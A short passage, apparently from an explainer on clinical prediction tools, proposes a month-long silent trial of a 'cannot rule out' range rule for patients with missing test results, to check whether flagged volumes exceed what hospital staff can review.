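A hospital can estimate this workload before it changes anyone's care. Chang and Wiens recommend evaluating their method alongside clinicians' decisions before relying on it, and a hospital can test the range rule the same way. For a month, the software would record which patients it would have marked "cannot rule out", why their test results were missing and what happened to them, without showing staff the marks. If the rule would have marked 300 patients a day and staff can review 40, the hospital has to narrow the ranges, find more capacity or decide openly which patients will not be reviewed.
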